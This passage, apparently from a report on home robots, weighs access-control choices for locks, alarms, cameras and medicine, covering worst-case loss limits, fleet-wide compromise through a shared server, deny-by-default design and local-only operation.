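Limiting the worst-case loss can change which design a family should choose. A $5,000 limit rules out both unlimited access to the lock and confirmation. Confirmation looked better on average, with an expected loss of $2,000, but the full $20,000 is still at risk whenever an adult approves the wrong request. Time-limited codes meet the limit if $4,000 is the most a burglar could take while the alarm still works. A family that could absorb an occasional large loss might still prefer confirmation, but one that would be ruined by it should choose the time-limited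 codes.

The family could also refuse some combinations, such as letting the robot control both the lock and the alarm. Willison's three-part rule and Meta's Rule of Two are similar in that a developer can apply them without estimating a probability. Refusing a combination makes some useful tasks harder. When the plumber comes, for example, one of the adults has to disarm the alarm from a phone. A ban on a combination of accounts also doesn't limit what the robot can do with its arms.

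None of these methods fully protects against insiders, because the person setting the limits may be the one who misuses the access. For cameras and the medicine dispenser, requiring agreement from the person most exposed to harm would be fairer, as long as that person is free to refuse. The parent should have the final say on cameras in her own room, even if the adults would worry less with them on.

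### One robot and a whole fleet

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 robots, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the expected number is 1,000, and the actual number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that all the robots depend on one server, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes over the server and every robot with it. The expected number is still 1,000, but the actual number is zero in most years and 100,000 in a year when someone takes over the server.

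For one family, p is 1% in both cases, so the break-even rule gives the same answer if ΔL is the same. But ΔL is likely to be larger when the whole fleet fails at once. A locksmith or a neighbour can help one household quickly, but a city with thousands of compromised robots would run short of locksmiths, and calls would overwhelm the maker's support line. Older people who rely on their robots might all need a human carer on the same day.

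The risk also accumulates. If the chance of losing the whole fleet is 1% each year, the chance of losing it at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

The maker can make it less likely that all the robots are compromised at once by dividing them into separate groups, though this doesn't lower the average number compromised. If there are ten groups of 10,000, and each group has an independent 1% chance of compromise a year, the expected number of compromised robots is still 1,000 a year. The chance that at least one group is compromised rises to about 9.6% a year, but losing all ten in the same year becomes extremely unlikely. This works only if the groups don't share a flaw.

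A family can't divide the maker's servers, and when it weighs its own benefits and risks, it has little reason to consider the other 99,999 homes. Makers, insurers and regulators therefore have a reason to demand narrower access than families would choose for themselves.

### How much access should be the default

Supporters of convenience by default want the robot to start with broad access and ask few questions. 1X's marketing comes close to this, although owners have to approve remote sessions by its staff. Anthropic took a similar approach when it replaced most of its coding agent's permission questions with an automatic check. The best argument for broad default access is that the benefits are immediate and people soon stop reading the questions. That argument is much stronger for access to the heating than for access to the front door. A bad default also affects every family that never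 changes it.

In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. If the designer makes a mistake, the system will probably refuse something it should allow, and users will quickly notice. A system that allows everything except what someone has forbidden tends to fail by allowing too much, which can go unnoticed for years, as it did with Ring's staff. Meta's Rule of Two is more permissive because it restricts only the most dangerous combinations.

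Restricting a robot's access harms some people much more than others. If NEO may not enter the bathroom, it can't clean it, which is a serious loss for an adult who can't do the cleaning themselves but only a nuisance for one who can. A person who uses a wheelchair and lives alone may have nobody else to open the door when the robot refuses. They may reasonably accept more risk for the same access, although they may also have more to lose if a hostile party takes control of the robot.

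Paulus Schoutsen, the founder of the open-source smart-home software Home Assistant, argued in *Perfect Home Automation* (2016) that a home's system should run in the home and not in the cloud. The argument also applies to robots. Without a maker's cloud, there is no central server through which an attacker could take over the fleet. Some useful help can work this way. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a laptop interpreted the user's muscle signals and sent commands to the robot over a local network, and a small language model running locally answered his questions about the controls.

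A local-only robot would still be vulnerable to Bluetooth attacks like UniPwn, to instructions in emails and to people in the house. Without at least one outside connection, it would also lose some benefits that families value, such as an alert on a daughter's phone when her mother falls. The maker couldn't repair a flaw centrally either, whereas DJI did so within days.

For most households, restricted access is the better default for locks, alarms, cameras and medicine, because mistakes with these can be serious and a whole fleet of robots may make the same ones. Heating can reasonably start with broader access. The setup should also make it easy to add what a person needs. Ding and colleagues provide a good model, since they began with the tasks each person wanted to do and then chose devices for those tasks. But their procedure took up to ten home sessions with an occupational therapist,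 and few people who buy a robot will have that much help.
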